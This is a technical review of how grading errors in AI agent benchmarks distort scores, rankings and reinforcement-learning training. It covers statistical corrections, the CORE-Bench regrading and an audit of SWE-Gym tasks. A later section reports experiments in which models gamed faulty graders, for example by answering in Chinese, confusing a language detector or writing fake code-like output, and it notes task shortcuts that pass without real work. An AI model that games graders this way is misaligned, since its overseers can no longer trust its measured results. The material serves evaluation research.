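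On an ordinary web or desktop task, a reviewer who overturns a zero should cite the relevant words of the instruction and the screenshot or tool output showing that the agent fulfilled them. For a blocked run, the reviewer should cite the failed call and evidence that the agent didn't cause the failure, such as the same valid call failing in a separate test. If the record is inconclusive, the reviewer should label the run "unclear", as Dong and colleagues did when the released evidence was insufficient. The operator should leave those zeros in place and report their number separately.

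## Effects on scores and rankings, and how to correct them

False-negative rewards lower an agent's score and undeserved passes raise it, so the net error can go either way. An operator who knows how often the grader makes each mistake can estimate the true success rate. But the estimate depends on the audit used to measure those error rates, and it can't correct a ranking if the grader wrongly fails some agents more often than others. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, regrading one agent's failures and removing a task raised the agent's score from 78% to 95%.

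### From the true success rate to the measured score

Let $p$ be the share of runs that truly succeed, $s$ the share of correct runs that the grader passes, and $f$ the share of wrong runs that it passes. The false-negative rate is then $1 - s$. Correct runs add $ps$ to the score and wrong runs add $(1-p)f$, so the measured score is

$$m = ps + (1-p)f.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

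Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) presents it as a way to estimate how many people have a disease from a test that makes mistakes. Those mistakes make the share of positive tests a bad estimate of how common the disease is, just as grading mistakes make the share of recorded passes a bad estimate of an agent's success rate.

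The expert labels for WebArena provide real values. The benchmark's rules passed 64 of 119 correct runs and 17 of 191 wrong ones, so $s$ is 0.538 and $f$ is 0.089. If an agent scores 40% under those rules, the estimate of its true success rate is

$$p = \frac{0.40 - 0.089}{0.538 - 0.089} \approx 69\%.$$

With this grader, an agent that never failed would score 54%, and one that never succeeded would score 9%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate is $p = f/(1 - s + f)$, which is 16% here. The raw score is too high for agents below that rate and too low for agents above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a more lenient grader, which rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Its errors cancel at 75%, so it overstates the accuracy of any model below that level.

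The formula also explains why the WebArena rules lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 24 points and Llama 3.3's by only 4. Most of the difference arose because Claude had more correct runs for the grader to reject. From the success rates judged by experts, 55.1% for Claude and 22.4% for Llama, the formula predicts measured scores of 33.6% and 19.0%. The actual scores were 30.8% and 18.4%. The fit is partly built in, because $s$ and $f$ come from a set that includes these runs.

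### Correcting from an audit of failures alone

Many audits look only at recorded failures. They give the false omission rate $w$, the share of recorded failures that were correct, but neither $s$ nor $f$. If every recorded pass is right, then

$$p = m + (1 - m)w.$$

Dong and colleagues found a $w$ of 10.7% for grader errors, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 16.6%. The table applies it to two agents:

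| Measured score | Corrected score | Range from the interval for $w$ | Implied false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.3% | 62.7–66.6% | 7% |
| 20% | 28.6% | 25.4–33.3% | 30% |

Applying one $w$ to both agents is risky because the false-negative rates in the last column could differ this much only if the two agents' correct work differs considerably in ways that affect grading. If the grader instead rejects 30% of correct runs from both agents, the agent that scored 60% actually succeeds on 86% of tasks, not 64%.

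As Lee and colleagues point out in general terms, a correction based on $w$ assumes that the audited runs and the new runs have the same success rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes only that the grader's pass rates for correct runs and for wrong runs are the same in both sets. So $s$ and $f$ are safer than $w$ to carry over from one agent to another, but measuring them requires auditing passes as well as failures.

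Blocked runs need a separate step. If a share $b$ of the recorded failures were blocked, the operator can leave them out of the total:

$$p = \frac{m + (1 - m)w}{1 - (1 - m)b}.$$

Dong and colleagues put $b$ at 4.7%, which raises the two corrected scores slightly, to 65.5% and 29.7%. This assumes the agent would have succeeded on the blocked runs as often as on the rest.

### Uncertainty from a small audit

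The ranges in the table come from an audit of 150 runs, but many operators will check fewer. If someone reviews 25 failures and finds 3 that were correct, $w$ is 12%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 30%. An agent with a measured score of 20% could then have a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 44%. Disagreement between reviewers adds uncertainty.

For the full correction, Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes both the benchmark's sampling error and the audit's. In the notation used here it is

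$$\text{Var}(p) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of benchmark runs, $n_1$ the number of correct runs in the audit and $n_0$ the number of wrong ones. Suppose the agent that scored 40% ran all 812 WebArena tasks. With the expert labels as the audit, its corrected score is 69% plus or minus 16 points.

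About three quarters of that variance comes from the second term, because the audit contained only 119 correct runs. Running more tasks would barely narrow the interval, but labelling more correct runs would. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot audit to see where the grader errs, followed by a larger one weighted towards the kind of run that contributes most to the uncertainty. (Their published interval also includes small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.)

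The correction divides by $s - f$, so if a grader passes correct runs only slightly more often than wrong ones, small errors in the audit become large errors in the result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used only three labelled examples of one class to correct the rates from a judge of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

No formula helps if the grader gives every run the same verdict, because there is no signal to rescale. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that an automatic check on a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, although people found 23 defects in them. A benchmark task whose tests reject every solution has the same problem, so someone has to read the runs.

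### When a ranking survives

If the grader has the same $s$ and $f$ for agents A and B, the difference between their measured scores is

$$m_A - m_B = (s - f)(p_A - p_B).$$

The better agent stays ahead as long as $s$ is larger than $f$, but its lead shrinks. With the WebArena values, a true lead of 10 points becomes 4.5, which is harder to distinguish from random variation.

*Benchmark Factory* (2026), a method for building agent benchmarks, reports that in one case, switching to a grader from another model family changed the level of the scores but not the ranking of the agents. An unchanged ranking is weak evidence that a grader is sound. In the same paper, a grader that read only the agent's own account of its work also preserved the ranking, even though its scores bunched between 0.90 and 1.00.

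Rankings can change when the grader rejects correct answers from some agents more often than from others. Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks and gives bare answers, and the grader passes 95% of its correct ones. Agent B succeeds on 65% but answers in full sentences, and the grader passes only 80% of its correct ones. If no wrong answers pass, A scores 57% and B scores 52%. Real faults have reordered agents on HAL and τ²-bench, and Xiao and Cai cite an audit of database-query benchmarks in which correcting the questions and reference queries changed the ranking of methods.

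Using one $s$ and one $f$ for every agent can't repair such a ranking, because it divides every difference by the same number, which can widen a lead but not reverse it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how misleading this can be. LLM judges graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but one judge could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones ($s - f$ was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen).

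| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from the accuracy in a human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. It was the only method in the table to get the direction right, but its interval still missed the true value. The comparison is therefore unresolved with a judge this poor.

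A shared correction can mislead even when the models' error rates look similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in their $s - f$ included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Undeserved passes can distort a ranking in the same way. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), checking the real final state cut the combined score of four agents from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' scores fell by 24.0 to 33.6 points, which changed which agents were in the leading group.

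### Why faults matter most near the top

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct runs and never passes a wrong one. No agent can then be expected to score above 90%, and the better the agent, the larger the share of its failures that are the grader's fault:

| True success rate | Measured score | Recorded failures that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.0% | 2% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 9% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 29% |
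| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |

Someone who reads 50 failures from the weakest agent will probably find only one that was actually correct work and conclude that the grader is fine. Among 50 failures from the strongest agent, about 33 will be correct work. Two agents with true success rates of 95% and 99% will score 85.5% and 89.1%, so both will appear to have more room for improvement than they do.

### CORE-Bench: 42%, 78% and 95%

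In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code and data of a published paper, installs the code's dependencies, runs it and answers questions about the results. In late November 2025, the HAL team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent, its standard scaffold for the benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and got 78%. He also noticed several grading errors. After three days of checks, the team announced a score of 95% on December 3, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

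The first jump, of 36 points, is a scaffold effect, since the same automatic grader produced both scores. Its size depends heavily on the model:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The second jump, from 78% to 95%, came from correcting the benchmark. Its developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the results. With three runs, that interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean, so it had zero width if all three runs gave exactly the same number. The grader then rejected correct answers that differed only by a tiny floating-point error. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the valid readings.

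According to the announcement, these faults affected eight tasks, and the team marked all of Opus 4.5's answers to them correct after checking them by hand. It also removed a ninth task because the code had to download a dataset from an address that no longer worked.

These counts don't quite add up. A score of 77.78% on 45 tasks is 35 passes and 10 failures. Eight more passes and one task fewer would make 43 out of 44, or 97.7%, but the team reported 95.5%, which is 42 out of 44. The figures would match if either one of the eight regraded tasks or the removed task had already been a pass. It's unclear from the announcement which explanation is right, but under either one, only 2 of the 10 recorded failures were genuine.

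The rise from 42% to 95% combines the switch from CORE-Agent to Claude Code with regrading. The two effects can't be separated exactly, because the team regraded only the Claude Code run, and the CORE-Agent run may also have included correct answers that the grader rejected.

Later results show that scaffolds still affect scores after a grader has been fixed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested both scaffolds on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% with Claude Code and 82.1% with CORE-Agent, a much smaller gap than before, though the tasks and settings had changed too. With GPT-5.4, the gap between CORE-Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI was 44 points. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) applied a common set of benchmark fixes and found that changing the scaffold raised GPT-5.4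 from 50.5% to 54.7% and its smallest version from 37.4% to 52.1%.

The grading faults had been in CORE-Bench from the start. When the benchmark came out, the best agents scored around 20%, and many runs ended before producing a result that could be wrongly rejected, because the agent couldn't install compatible versions of the software. Stronger agents finished the tasks and sometimes used a valid method that the developers hadn't expected.

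Even a careful check can miss a fault in a task. In one task, agents had to identify which line in a plot was highest at a certain point, and the developers' three test runs all gave the same answer. Nadgir and colleagues became suspicious when several agents failed the task without any visible mistake. They ran the code twice more and found that its answer varied from run to run.

### Choices after finding a fault

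| Choice | When it fits | What it requires for other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the grader | The stored result is enough to decide | Regrade every stored run |
| Repair the task | The instruction or environment was wrong | Run the task again with every agent |
| Exclude the task | Nobody can repair it, or its answer is uncertain | Recompute every score on the remaining tasks |
| Rerun | A temporary fault affected some runs | Apply the same rerun rule, regardless of score |
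| Adjudicate by hand | A few results need human judgment | Review the same task for every agent |

Adjudication is quick, but it corrects only the run under review, so the grader will still fail the next agent that gives the same answer. The CORE-Bench team first made these decisions manually and later turned them into grading rules. The v1.1 grader tolerates floating-point differences and accepts an unrounded result when the reference is rounded. It also lists several accepted answers for certain questions, such as one where the same quantity appears in two plots.

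Exclusion is simple but changes what the benchmark measures. If the faulty tasks are also the hard ones, removing them raises every score simply because the remaining tasks are easier. Sometimes only part of a task needs to be excluded. Xiao and Cai point to ELT-Bench-Verified, a data-engineering benchmark whose developers repaired the evaluation scripts and dropped only the columns with unreliable reference values.

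Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that their automatic auditor flagged from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores changed enough to affect rankings, even when they removed only the tasks with major faults. Because the auditor also makes mistakes, they recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted scores.

### The objection to auditing only failures

An audit that looks only at failures can turn zeros into ones but never ones into zeros, so it can only raise the score. If $v$ is the share of recorded passes that are wrong, the full formula is

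$$p = m(1 - v) + (1 - m)w.$$

For the agent that scored 60%, a $w$ of 10.7% adds 4.3 points. If just 7.1% of its passes were undeserved, the two errors would cancel and the raw score would be correct. That rate is plausible, since the experts rejected 21% of WebArena's recorded passes. Correcting only the failures in that set would give a success rate of 43.9%, compared with the experts' figure of 38.4%. On OSWorld-Verified, correcting only the failures was safe because every recorded pass had been confirmed.

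The December correction to CORE-Bench dealt only with failures, and it made the benchmark look solved. When Nadgir and colleagues also examined passes, they found that in 20 of the 45 tasks an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. An agent could answer one question by counting rows in an existing file, and another by guessing a line's label from the plotting software's default colours. They also found errors in 15 tasks, four of which had a shortcut as well. The repaired benchmark kept 29 of the original tasks and added 10 new ones. Top agents still scored between 97% and 100% on it, so the conclusion that agents had mastered this kind of task held up, though the December audit alone couldn't have established that.

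Leaderboards can also mix regraded and unregraded scores. On HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, only the top entry, at 95%, has a manually validated score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, second with the same scaffold, is listed at 62% without regrading. If its answers to the same eight tasks were also correct but rejected, its score would be about 82%.

Reading only the best agent's runs can help repair the tasks, but adding the recovered passes to its score would give it an advantage over models whose runs nobody read. The best agent is a reasonable place to start because its failures contain the most correct work scored as zero. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, examined about 60 runs by GPT-6 Astra, the best model when the analysis began, and found correct results that the grader had marked as failures. The paper blames much of this kind of fault on task writers who,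 to keep pass rates low, make the checks so demanding that even an expert's correct solution may fail.

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. They often retest only the samples on which a new test and an established one disagree, so they miss errors that both tests share. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a multicentre study of a test for respiratory infections, reports that a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but it doesn't reclassify any results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also keeps the original figures as its main results and presents the follow-up tests separately.

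Benchmark operators can answer most of the objection in three ways:

- **Audit passes too.** A random sample of 100 passes with no errors would put the upper 95% limit for $v$ at 3.7%, which could lower a score of 60% by at most about 2 points. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to screen passes and failures, then read every failure but only the passes that it had flagged, so their audit still gave failures more attention.
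- **Regrade every agent in the same way.** Once a review of one agent exposes a fault, the operator should write the correction into the grader and apply it to all stored runs, including those that had passed.
- **Give each grader a version number.** *Benchmark Factory* freezes the grader together with the benchmark, because a score threshold set for one grader may be wrong for another. Scores from different versions belong in separate columns until someone has regraded the old runs.

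These measures can't remove every bias. The strongest agents still reveal faults that weaker ones never reach, so the tasks that strong agents solve will be better tested than the rest. Nadgir and colleagues will therefore keep updating v1.1 as new faults appear.

### What to report

A published score should include enough information for a reader to redo the correction:

- The number of passes and tasks under the original grader, with the corrected score beside it and the formula or review that produced it.
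- The versions of the tasks, grader and scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI than with a later one.
- How many failures and how many passes people reviewed, how they chose them, which agents the runs came from and how often reviewers agreed.
- The estimated error rates with their intervals, and whether the interval for the corrected score includes the uncertainty of the audit. Blocked and unclear runs need their own counts.
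- For a comparison, separate error rates for each agent. Fiedler advises weakening the claim if these differ a lot or the grader is poor, and warns against picking whichever correction gives the most favourable result.
- Every task repaired or excluded, and every known fault still in place. The audit log in *Auditing the Audit* (2026) records when the researchers found each problem, which results it affected and how the numbers changed, and it lists three problems that they haven't fixed.
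- The trajectories themselves, with screenshots, tool outputs and timestamps, so that others can check the verdicts.

In the December CORE-Bench result, Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code passed 35 of 45 tasks under the original grader. After a manual review of its failures and the removal of one task, it scored 42 of 44. Passes were not audited, and no other agent was regraded.

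## When false-negative rewards are used to train agents

Developers also use tasks and graders like those in benchmarks to train agents. Scoring correct work as zero then teaches the agent to avoid what it did correctly. When one team removed or repaired coding tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, agents trained on the resulting set scored 2.4 to 2.7 points higher on other benchmarks. Dropping the tasks the model never solved, a common shortcut, brought no clear gain.

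### How GRPO uses rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a training program adjusts its weights so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and every attempt $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

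Suppose the model makes eight attempts and four are correct. With correct grading, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects two of the correct attempts, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43.

| Grading | Correct and rewarded | Correct but rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct attempts pass | +1.00 (4 attempts) | – | −1.00 (4 attempts) |
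| Two correct attempts rejected | +1.73 (2 attempts) | −0.58 (2 attempts) | −0.58 (4 attempts) |
| All correct attempts rejected | – | 0 (4 attempts) | 0 (4 attempts) |

In the second case, training discourages the two correct solutions that were rejected just as much as the wrong ones, and strongly favours the two that passed. In the third, all rewards are equal, so the group provides no training signal.

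The four correct attempts in the second case still have an average advantage of +0.58, compared with −0.58 for the wrong ones. So if the grader rejects correct work at random, the model keeps learning, but from a weaker signal. If the grader always rejects the same kind of correct work, the model learns to avoid that kind.

### An audit of SWE-Gym

SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 coding tasks for training agents. As in SWE-bench, each task pairs an issue from a real project with hidden tests, which may demand details that the issue doesn't mention. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how common such tests are and how they affect training. Their audit had four steps:

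1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every assertion, meaning every single check, in the tests that a fix has to turn from fail to pass. They flagged any that might reject a correct fix. They could see the code and the developer's own fix, but not how often agents solved the task.
2. For each flagged assertion, both models wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the developer's fix in the disputed detail.
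3. They ran the hidden tests on these fixes. A task counted as flawed if a flagged assertion rejected a fix that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's fix and the two debated. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

Running a fix proves that the test depends on the disputed detail, but a model still judges whether the fix is reasonable. Two members of the team therefore labelled a sample without seeing the model's verdicts. Both found that the tested detail was left open in 33 of 45 flagged assertions, so the audit probably counts some fair tests as flawed. It seems to miss few flawed tests, because closer checks of 79 randomly chosen tasks that it had cleared found only two flawed tests.

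Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) were flawed. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. Other tests required an unspecified interface, an exact message or an arbitrary design choice. The team repaired 184 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue and removed the other flawed ones, leaving 1,087 audited tasks.

The flaws were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. The team had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, the model never solved 77, and 57 of these (74%) had flaws that the team could not repair. Of the 435 it sometimes solved, 85 (20%) had such flaws. Human annotators' labels from an earlier study show a similar contrast, 61% against 21%.

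A pass rate of zero is weak evidence that a task is difficult. One task was based on an issue about removing a nonexistent permission, which raised no error. The hidden test required an exact error message, but the issue didn't include its wording. The model passed in none of its eight attempts. After the team added the wording to the issue, the model passed in seven.

### Which flawed tasks influence training

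A task influences GRPO only if its attempts get different rewards. During three training runs on the 512 tasks, 2,365 of 3,840 groups met this condition:

| Flawed tasks | Share of all tasks | Share of groups with a training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved (57) | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved (85) | 16.6% | 19.5% |

The flawed tasks that were never solved mostly wasted computing time. Those that were sometimes solved supplied almost a fifth of the training signal, and part of that signal was misleading. The team could disable every flagged assertion on 20 of these tasks, and when it reran the tests, 30% of the attempts that had scored zero passed.

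One of the sometimes-solved tasks comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The issue asks developers to discourage a certain kind of input but doesn't say how to word the warning, while the hidden test requires the original developer's exact sentence. In one group of eight, every attempt added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. By the formula above, the two get +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so training rewards the model for reproducing a sentence it could not have found in the issue. (Zhang and colleagues trained with a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.)

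The rare reward on a task that agents almost never solve can also be misleading. One task was to make a single function return long lists in pages, but the tests required the same change in a second function. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 made the requested change but received no reward. The only rewarded attempt had also changed the second function.

### Results of training on audited tasks

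Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had the same numbers of never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks and nearly equal average pass rates. They trained on each set three times with different random seeds and tested the resulting models on tasks from projects absent from the training data. The table gives success rates with their standard deviation over the three runs.

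| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1% | 53.5 ± 2.1% | +1.4 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 ± 2.1% | 51.4 ± 3.0% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1% | 56.2 ± 1.3% | +3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests to catch wrong fixes | 62.6 ± 1.0% | 57.3 ± 3.7% | +4.5 |

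Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than those trained on the original tasks. Results from individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. This is good evidence for one model and one training recipe, but three runs of 80 steps can't show how large the gain would be for a bigger model or longer training.

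Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of replacing flawed tasks with sound ones. The audited set may have produced the gain because fewer of its groups reward the wrong thing, because the model can eventually learn from the set's never-solved tasks, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Why dropping unsolved tasks did not help

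Many training recipes drop tasks that the model never solves, because they produce no signal. Here, this filter would have discarded 40% of the flawed tasks, but those tasks accounted for only 4% of the groups in which a flawed task produced a signal. It would have kept every flawed task that the model sometimes solved. After the team replaced the never-solved tasks with others from the same source, flawed tasks still made up 19.9% of the groups with a signal.

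The replacement did give the model more to learn from. The share of groups in which every attempt scored zero fell from 20.7% to 8.3%, and training reward was the highest of any set. Neither figure shows whether the rewards were correct. The filter also removed hard tasks with sound tests.

The filter's result is less certain than the audit's. One of the filter's three runs scored 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filter's average gain would be 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the original tasks and 3.9 for the audited ones.

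Someone with a limited budget should therefore start by auditing the tasks that the model solves only some of the time. The full audit cost at least $1.30 per task. Asking a model to rate the assertions, without running any fixes, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT. Nobody has yet tested whether this cheaper audit improves training as much.

### Random grading errors

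Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when GRPO still learns from a grader that makes random mistakes. As in the previous section, let $s$ be the share of correct attempts that the grader passes and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The average advantage of correct attempts then exceeds that of wrong ones by

$$\frac{s - f}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the worked example with two rejections, $s$ is 0.5 and $f$ is 0, which gives 0.5 / 0.43, or about 1.15. With correct grading the gap is 2.

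If $q$ is the probability that an attempt is wrong and $\eta$ the learning rate, the simplest version of the theory gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{s-f}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2.$$

Only $s - f$ can change the sign of the right-hand side. The model improves if the grader passes correct work more often than wrong work, stays the same if the two rates are equal, and gets worse if wrong work passes more often. Random false negatives alone can't make the model worse, because when $f = 0$, any positive $s$ is enough for it to improve. The model learns nothing from a task it never solves, because the right-hand side is zero when $q$ is 1.

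Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and randomly flipped some of the rewards. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| Correct attempts passed ($s$) | Wrong attempts passed ($f$) | $s - f$ | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
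| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $s - f$ predicted the direction each time. The theory also predicts that noise only slows learning and that every run with a positive $s - f$ eventually reaches the same level. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. Slower learning still matters to a developer with a fixed budget, because the agent will be weaker when training ends.

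Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the noise in the reward for an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted the results of a whole group, so that failed tests counted as passed and passed tests as failed. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the trained model scored within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached without noise. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and much larger from 40% upwards. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be more than 1 point.

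Inverting every reward in a group is mild noise because it exactly reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1 - 2p)$ times the correct one, so it still has the correct sign for any $p$ below 50%. Inverting the rewards of single attempts also disturbs the comparisons within a group. At a rate of 10%, this lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, though with just two runs.

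Plesner and colleagues resampled the noise each time a task came up, whereas the grader in a faulty benchmark task rejects the same correct solution every time.

### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that consistently make the same mistake. The researchers trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer, and built specific faults into the grader.

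In the most extreme case of false negatives, the grader gave zero to every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct work, but Qwen got around it by learning to answer in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models' arithmetic then improved too, though later than with a sound grader. The researchers measured success only by whether the arithmetic was correct, and a user who wanted a readable English answer would not consider either model recovered.

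A model can recover like this only if some correct attempt earns a reward. If a grader rejects every answer to one type of question, the model learns nothing from those questions. The flawed tasks in SWE-Gym that were never solved are an example.

False positives had worse effects than false negatives. When the grader passed any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing code-like text with made-up results. Its success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader, according to Gupta and Joshi. Passing any answer that contained "Certainly" did less damage because the model could use the word and still calculate correctly, but its success rate stalled at 64.3%.

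The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A grader that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the second grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

Wrong reference answers cause both false negatives and false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in mathematics that replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

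### Are false negatives less harmful than false positives?

Many researchers think false negatives harm training less than false positives do, and the mechanism is plausible. When good work goes unrewarded, the model can still learn from other correct attempts, but rewarding bad work makes it more common. The arithmetic experiments support this view, since false negatives delayed learning while false positives stalled or destroyed it.

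The direct comparison is less convincing because the difference was small and the training run was short. With the same $s - f$ of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 16.0% with only false negatives and 14.6% with only false positives. Their mathematics suggests that the order might change later in training. Near the end, the share of wrong attempts shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the grader never rejects correct work, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does.

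Plesner and colleagues also varied the false-negative and false-positive rates separately, but their design can't show which kind of error is more harmful. It either rejected all the correct attempts in a group or passed all the wrong ones. In both cases every attempt in the group gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group, and swapping the two error rates makes no difference.

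False negatives from real graders lower final accuracy. In mathematics, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based grader reached 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second model recovered wrongly rejected answers. In the SWE-Gym study, dealing with false negatives brought a measurable gain, while extra tests that caught a quarter of the false positives brought no detectable gain. False positives may still be harmful, because the tests in the two held-out benchmarks also accept some wrong fixes. Zhang and colleagues mention a concurrent study, *Arctic-SWE*, that found a gain from stricter tests but trained only once per condition.

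False negatives alone never caused a collapse in these experiments, so the claim holds for the worst case, but it doesn't justify leaving false negatives in the training data.

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics or coding. The models in the noise experiments solved math problems or wrote short programs in a single response. SWE-Gym trains agents that work over many steps, but in code repositories. None of these studies trained a web agent on rewards from a string comparison or a check of a website's final state. Scoring a correct run as zero could do more damage there, because it discourages every step of a long run, but nobody has measured this. Most of the studies also use Qwen models. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use them.

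### Correcting the rewards from an imperfect judge

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained desktop agents with rewards from an LLM judge that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. They measured the judge's error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes and replaced each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

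This is the Rogan-Gladen correction from the previous section, applied to single runs. With the WebArena values ($s = 0.538$, $f = 0.089$), a pass becomes a reward of 2.03 and a failure becomes −0.20. Over many runs, correct work then gets an average reward of 1 and wrong work gets an average of 0. A correct run that the grader rejected still gets −0.20, because the formula corrects only the average.

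The researchers trained one agent per operating system:

| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 points on average. The reason is unclear, because within each operating system the correction shifts and scales every reward by the same amounts. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such a change should not affect this type of training in expectation, though it can affect stability. The larger rewards may have acted like a higher learning rate. With a single agent for all three systems, the average gain was only 1.6 points. The published success rates also have no error bars.

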